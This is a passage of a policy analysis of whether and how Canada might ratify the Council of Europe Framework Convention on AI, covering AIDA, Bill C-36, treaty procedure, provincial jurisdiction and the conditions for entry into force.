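AIDA, the AI part of Bill C-27, would have filled part of this gap. The government introduced the bill in June 2022. AIDA would have required companies responsible for "high-impact" AI systems to identify and reduce risks of harm and biased output, monitor their safeguards and publish plain-language descriptions of the systems. They would also have had to notify the minister if a system caused, or was likely to cause, material harm. In 2023 the government proposed a list of the main kinds of high-impact system. The list included systems that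 decide whether individuals receive a service, so it would probably have covered the bank's tool.

AIDA's provisions on risk resembled the Convention's, but the bill was narrower. It defined harm as physical or psychological injury, damage to property or economic loss to individuals, and it dealt with discrimination separately as biased output. It had no general provision for harm to democracy or the rule of law. As introduced, it gave people no right to complain about a system that had harmed them. The minister could delegate enforcement to an AI and Data Commissioner, but the commissioner would have been an official in the minister's own department, which was hard to reconcile with the Convention's requirement for independent oversight. The bill also excluded federal government institutions, which the Convention covers most strictly.

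Passing AIDA would therefore have given Canada substantial measures to cite in an Article 3 declaration, but the government would still have had to add remedies and independent oversight to apply the Convention fully to companies.

Bill C-27 died when Parliament was prorogued on 6 January 2025, according to the law firm Gowling WLG. Canada signed the Convention five weeks later. In a bulletin on the privacy bill that followed, the law firm Fasken (2026) wrote that widespread criticism of AIDA, and of the decision to combine it with privacy reform, had slowed Bill C-27's progress.

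### The 2026 strategy

The government did not bring AIDA back. On 4 June 2026 it released *AI for All*, a five-year national strategy to speed up AI adoption, strengthen domestic capacity and build public trust. Fasken's *Canada's National AI Strategy* (2026) describes it as a targeted policy framework without a new general AI statute. One of the strategy's six pillars is protecting Canadians and safeguarding democracy, which fits the Convention's purpose. Another law firm, Miller Thomson, concluded that the government had no current plans for comprehensive AI legislation and was unlikely to revive AIDA, though the firm saw the strategy as an outline for possible future laws and regulations.

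Blair Attard-Frost, who studies AI governance at the University of Alberta, called the proposed regulatory framework "mostly voluntary and opaque", according to BetaKit's *Canada’s AI strategy promises to protect citizens*. Attard-Frost had the impression that the government knows it has to regulate but fears driving away investment.

A voluntary approach would not automatically break the Convention, because the explanatory report allows voluntary measures for companies. Canada may find it harder to defend a lack of transparency about which companies have agreed to do what. It would have to report on how it addressed private-sector risks, and without that information other governments would have little evidence to judge by. A code of conduct also would not protect a bank's customers if the bank had not signed it.

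### Bill C-36

The government took a more concrete step on 15 June 2026, when it introduced Bill C-36, which would replace the main privacy provisions of PIPEDA. In its backgrounder, the Government of Canada (2026) called the bill a key element of the AI strategy. Hicks Morley's *Canada Tables Bill C-36, the Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act* (2026) notes that the bill would apply, as PIPEDA does, to personal information that organisations use in commercial activities. That includes the information a bank feeds into a scoring tool.

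Section 63 would make the greatest difference to the bank's customer. As Gowling WLG explains, it covers automated predictions, recommendations and decisions that could have "a legal or similarly significant effect" on someone. Refusing a loan would very likely qualify. If the customer asked, the bank would have to disclose what type of personal information the system used, where the information came from and which factors mattered most. The customer could then make written representations to an employee with the power to review the decision.

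The customer could also complain to a new Privacy and Consumer Data Commissioner, and could sue for damages once the authorities had established a violation. Administrative penalties could reach C$10 million or 3% of the company's global revenue, whichever was greater, with higher fines for the most serious offences.

For this customer, Bill C-36 would come close to the Convention's provisions on information and complaints, but it would do less about risk. A company would need a privacy impact assessment before sending personal information abroad, or before relying on its "legitimate interest" to use information without consent. Those assessments concern privacy, whereas the Convention's risk framework also covers discrimination, democracy and the rule of law, and provides for testing and continued monitoring. The bill contains no stand-alone rules on AI, and a privacy law would be of little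 use if a company used AI to flood an election campaign with false messages without drawing on personal information.

The Digital Safety and Data Protection Commission could oversee companies' compliance. It would be an independent regulator that includes the new commissioner, but its creation depends on a separate bill, C-34. The Commission would have to weigh economic growth, competition and innovation along with privacy when using its powers. The Convention allows governments to balance competing interests, so this requirement is not a defect in itself, but it could affect how strictly the Commission acted.

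None of these protections is available yet. Parliament of Canada's *An Act to enact the Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act* (2026) shows that by late July the bill had passed first reading but the House of Commons had not begun second-reading debate. Parliament Audit's *Canada's New Privacy Bill Carries the Biggest Penalties in Its History* (2026), citing the law professor Michael Geist, reports that the bill will probably come into force around 2030.

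If Canada ratified the Convention before then, it would have to base its declaration mainly on PIPEDA, human rights law and voluntary measures. That would probably be enough for a declaration like Ukraine's, since the treaty sets a low minimum for companies. A promise to apply the treaty in full would be much harder to keep, even with Bill C-36 in force, unless Canada also required companies to assess and manage the wider risks of their AI systems.

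## Canada's signature and the steps to ratification

Canada did not sign the Convention when it opened for signature in Vilnius, Lithuania, on 5 September 2024. The EU, the United States, the United Kingdom, Israel and six smaller European states signed that day. Canada signed in Paris five months later, and the most recent treaty records show no ratification. Canada would be bound by the Convention's duties only if it ratified the treaty, and the federal cabinet, not Parliament, decides whether to ratify.

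### The decision to sign

In late October 2024 the government was still deciding whether to sign the convention. Hemmadi (2024) reported in *Canada mulls signing up to first global treaty on AI* that Global Affairs Canada was "pleased with the outcomes for this treaty" and "actively assessing" it. The department was consulting provinces, territories and Indigenous groups on the decision.

Yukon's government supported the convention and thought it struck a responsible balance between AI's benefits and risks. Quebec and Nova Scotia were still analysing it. British Columbia, New Brunswick and Saskatchewan declined to comment, citing rules about recent or upcoming elections. These replies are weak evidence of provincial opinion, because the only government in favour runs a territory of fewer than 50,000 people and Hemmadi gives no position for Ontario or Alberta.

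Canadian procedure may account for some of the delay. The Government of Canada's *Treaties not requiring parliamentary approval* (2026), a reply to a questionnaire, explains that Cabinet must normally approve a negotiated text before anyone signs it. Officials would also normally have made an initial assessment of whether federal law was consistent with the treaty. The government has therefore probably already compared the Convention with federal law, but no such assessment appears to be public.

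Canada signed the convention on 11 February 2025, alongside Japan, during the AI Action Summit hosted by France. The ceremony came just before an event on African engagement in global AI governance (Council of Europe, 2025). In the Global Affairs Canada news release, Mélanie Joly, then foreign minister, said the treaty would reinforce human rights and democratic norms and strengthen cooperation on AI, including in developing countries.

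François-Philippe Champagne, the industry minister, spoke of safeguarding democratic principles and linked the signature to Canada's 2025 presidency of the G7. Ginette Petitpas Taylor, president of the Treasury Board, said the Convention matched the government's forthcoming AI strategy for the federal public service. None of the three mentioned private companies. In the release, the government promised further engagement with Canadian partners "throughout the implementation process", which suggests it expected to go further, but it gave no date for ratification.

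### What a signatory owes

A signature has a small legal effect. Under Article 18 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state that has signed subject to ratification must not do anything that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. In *Canada's Approach to the Treaty-Making Process*, a study for the Library of Parliament, Barnett (2021) adds that signing shows agreement in principle and an intention to become bound.

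The Convention's purpose of keeping AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law is so broad that it is hard to say what would defeat it. A federal programme that used AI to strike one ethnic group off the voters' list would clearly do so, although the Charter already forbids it. Relying on voluntary codes for companies would almost certainly not be a breach, because Article 18 stops a government from undermining a treaty but does not require it to start carrying the treaty out.

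Canada therefore does not yet have to provide the Convention's remedies, designate an oversight body or report to the other parties. A person refused a loan by an AI system gains no new right from the signature. Canada could end even its limited duty by making clear that it does not intend to join, as the United States did in 2002 with the treaty that created the International Criminal Court.

Canada has since also signed the United Nations cybercrime convention late. It skipped the signing ceremony in October 2025 and signed the following July. Geist (2026), in *A Surveillance Treaty in Disguise*, criticised the government for not explaining what had changed, while noting that only ratification creates binding obligations. A government can take credit for signing a treaty long before it has to change anything at home.

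### From tabling to deposit

The next formal step is to table the treaty in the House of Commons. Under the Government of Canada's *Policy on Tabling of Treaties in Parliament*, the foreign minister tables each treaty after signature and before ratification, then waits at least 21 sitting days, or a little over four weeks if the House sits every weekday. Members can debate the treaty and vote on it, but the vote has no legal force.

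The explanatory memorandum that accompanies the treaty may be the most useful part of this step. It must set out the main obligations, the reasons for joining, how Canada will implement the treaty, which parts fall under provincial jurisdiction, and any reservations or declarations. If the government has not already announced how it plans to deal with private companies, the memorandum would be the public's first chance to find out.

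Digital Policy Alert's timeline, *Canada signing and ratification of Council of Europe Framework Convention*, listed no step after the signature as of June 2026. This is weak evidence that Canada had taken none, because a policy tracker could miss the treaty's tabling in Parliament.

The 21-day wait is only a policy, and the prime minister can approve an exemption, for instance when ratification is urgent. In October 2025 the House debated Bill C-228, a Bloc Québécois proposal to legally require tabling and the wait. The bill's sponsor, Mario Simard, wanted the rule to apply to treaties systematically (openparliament.ca, *An Act to amend the Department of Foreign Affairs, Trade and Development*, 2025). The bill would not have given the House a veto.

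After the 21-day waiting period, the government must decide whether it needs a new law. Treaties do not automatically become part of Canadian law, and the government says it will not take on treaty obligations unless it is satisfied that domestic law complies or will comply. If a new law is needed, ministers introduce a bill and ratify the treaty only after Parliament has passed it.

Canada may not need a new bill to ratify the Convention. Barnett notes that Canada has traditionally ratified many human rights treaties on the basis that its existing laws were consistent with them. The Convention suits this approach because existing laws and administrative measures can count toward compliance. The government would still have to close the gaps in oversight and in coverage of Crown corporations, and some of this could require legislation.

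Cabinet would then issue an order authorising the foreign minister to ratify. Canada would deposit its instrument of ratification with the Secretary General of the Council of Europe and would have to make its Article 3 declaration at the same time.

Ratification could affect Canadian court decisions even without a new statute. In *Baker* (1999), the Supreme Court held that officials deciding on a mother's deportation should have given weight to her children's best interests. The Court drew on the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, which Canada had ratified but not written into domestic law. A court might use the AI Convention in a similar way when reviewing a government decision that relied on AI. It would have much less reason to do so while Canada is only a signatory.

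### The provinces and the federal clause

The federal government can ratify a treaty on any subject, but Parliament cannot always pass the laws needed to carry it out. This rule comes from the *Labour Conventions* case of 1937. Canada had ratified international agreements on working hours, weekly rest and minimum wages, and Parliament had passed statutes to implement them. The Judicial Committee of the Privy Council in London, then Canada's highest court of appeal, struck down the statutes. It held that those matters belonged to the provinces and that a treaty did not give Parliament powers it otherwise lacked.

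The case matters for AI because provinces run or regulate many of the services where automated decisions can do the most harm, including hospitals, schools, social assistance and much of policing. Suppose a school board in Alberta used an AI tool to choose which pupils received extra support. The board would count as a public authority under the Convention, so its pupils would be entitled to the treaty's safeguards. Parliament could not simply impose those safeguards on the board by law, so Alberta would have to provide them.

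If Alberta did nothing, other governments would still hold Canada responsible, because a state cannot use its domestic law to excuse breaking a treaty. Barnett cites *Waldman v. Canada*, in which a UN human rights body criticised Ontario's public funding of separate Catholic schools. The body dealt with the federal government over the violation, even though Canada's constitution protects those schools.

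Article 33 of the Council of Europe treaty addresses this problem by allowing a federal state to reserve the right to take on obligations consistent with its division of powers, provided that the Convention still applies to its central government. For matters under provincial control, the federal government would have to inform the provinces of the relevant provisions "with its favourable opinion" and encourage them to act, but it would not have to guarantee that they did.

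Canada did not make this reservation when signing, but can do so when it deposits its instrument of ratification. The reservation would make ratification easier but weaken the convention's protection for people in Canada. Federal departments would have to comply, while the pupils in Alberta would depend on whether their province chose to follow the federal government's advice.

The provinces also have political influence over the timing. Ratification does not legally require their consent, but Barnett describes a federal policy of waiting until every affected jurisdiction supports it. The Government of Canada went further in its 2026 reply, saying that Canada must ensure any necessary provincial legislation is in place before a treaty takes effect for the country. The federal clause could reduce how much provincial legislation is necessary, but Ottawa would probably still not ratify over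 the objections of a large province such as Quebec, which was still studying the text in 2024.

### Entry into force

The Convention is some way from taking effect. Under Article 30, "five signatories, including at least three member States of the Council of Europe" must consent to be bound. The treaty then enters into force on the first day of the month after a three-month waiting period ends. If the fifth ratification came on 10 January, for example, the Convention would take effect on 1 May. The same waiting period applies to any signatory that ratifies later.

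The Dutch government's record of the treaty, saved on 23 October 2026, lists 20 states and the EU as signatories. Only the EU had ratified it by then, on 15 May 2026, during a session of the Committee of Ministers in Chișinău, Moldova (Council of Europe, 2026). The Council of Europe's website already describes the EU as a party, but the treaty does not yet bind the EU or anyone else.

| Condition | Required | Reached by October 2026 | Still needed |
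|---|---|---|---|
| Ratifications by signatories | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Of these, by Council of Europe member states | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The EU's ratification counts towards the five required, but the EU is not a member state of the Council of Europe. None of its 27 countries has signed separately. Unless some of them do, the three ratifications required from member states will have to come from the 15 Council members outside the EU that have signed, such as Norway, Switzerland, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. Canada is not a member state either, so its ratification would count towards the four still missing but not towards those three.

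Armenia, North Macedonia and Albania signed the convention in the first half of 2026, but a signature doesn't count toward entry into force until the state ratifies.

### The cybercrime precedent

Canada took more than 13 years to ratify an earlier Council of Europe treaty, the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, which it signed in November 2001 and ratified in July 2015. That treaty requires governments to give investigators specific powers, such as ordering a company to preserve computer data. Several bills that would have expanded police powers online failed. Parliament then passed the Protecting Canadians from Online Crime Act in December 2014, which cleared the way for ratification.

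Canada's experience with the Budapest Convention is only partly reassuring. Canada had to change its criminal law to join that convention, whereas it could probably meet much of the AI Convention through existing laws and government policy. But criminal law is a federal responsibility, so Ottawa needed far less from the provinces than it would for AI in schools and hospitals. The Budapest case does show that Canada can ratify a convention more than a decade after signing it.

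### Whether to ratify soon

The best practical argument for ratifying soon is that only parties to the Convention have seats in the Conference of the Parties, which will recommend how to interpret the treaty and decide the format of national reports. The Conference must adopt its rules of procedure by consensus within 12 months of entry into force, so countries that join early will shape how closely governments examine one another.

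A country that did not help negotiate the treaty can join only if the existing parties agree unanimously. Amendments need approval from the Committee of Ministers, where Canada has no seat, but they take effect only after every party accepts them. Ratifying the Convention would therefore give Canada, which took part in the negotiations without a vote, a veto over amendments.

Hoxtell argues that the treaty's future value depends partly on whether countries outside Europe ratify it. Canada's decision could therefore matter more than its position did during the negotiations, when the United States led the non-European group. Canada could be the first country from that group to ratify, which would make the Convention harder to dismiss as a European project.

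Another reason is credibility, since a long delay would invite the charge of inconsistency that Canadian groups made in their open letter to ministers, especially as Canada keeps endorsing other initiatives. In September 2026 it joined a statement by 20 countries at the United Nations calling for stronger oversight of AI (BNN Bloomberg, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*, 2026). In November it signed a declaration on AI safety and security alongside other governments and companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere (Nichols, *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). Neither move commits Canada to ratifying the Convention, and no government statement since the signing appears to set a date for doing so.

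The first argument for waiting is the government's own rule that Canadian law must be ready before ratification. Canada has no general AI law, and its privacy bill is probably years from taking effect. If Canada ratified now, it would therefore probably make a vague declaration under Article 3 and use the federal clause to limit its responsibility for the provinces. That would be lawful, but it could encourage other governments to do equally little.

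The position of the United States gives Canada another reason for caution. Lamont doubted in 2024 that the US Senate would ratify the Convention, and BNN Bloomberg reported that Washington was rejecting any push to regulate AI at the UN meeting in September 2026. A Canadian government worried about investment might not want to accept obligations that its largest trading partner had avoided. But the Convention places so few direct obligations on companies that ratifying it need not put Canadian firms at much of a disadvantage.

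Joining would also bring modest administrative and financial obligations. Canada would have to report on its progress and contribute to the Conference's budget, in an amount agreed with the Committee of Ministers. It could withdraw at any time, with effect after roughly three to four months.

Only one of the five necessary ratifications has been made, so Canada loses little by waiting while it consults the provinces and prepares a serious declaration. It would lose more by waiting once several Council of Europe members had ratified, because the parties could then settle the Conference's rules before Canada joined.
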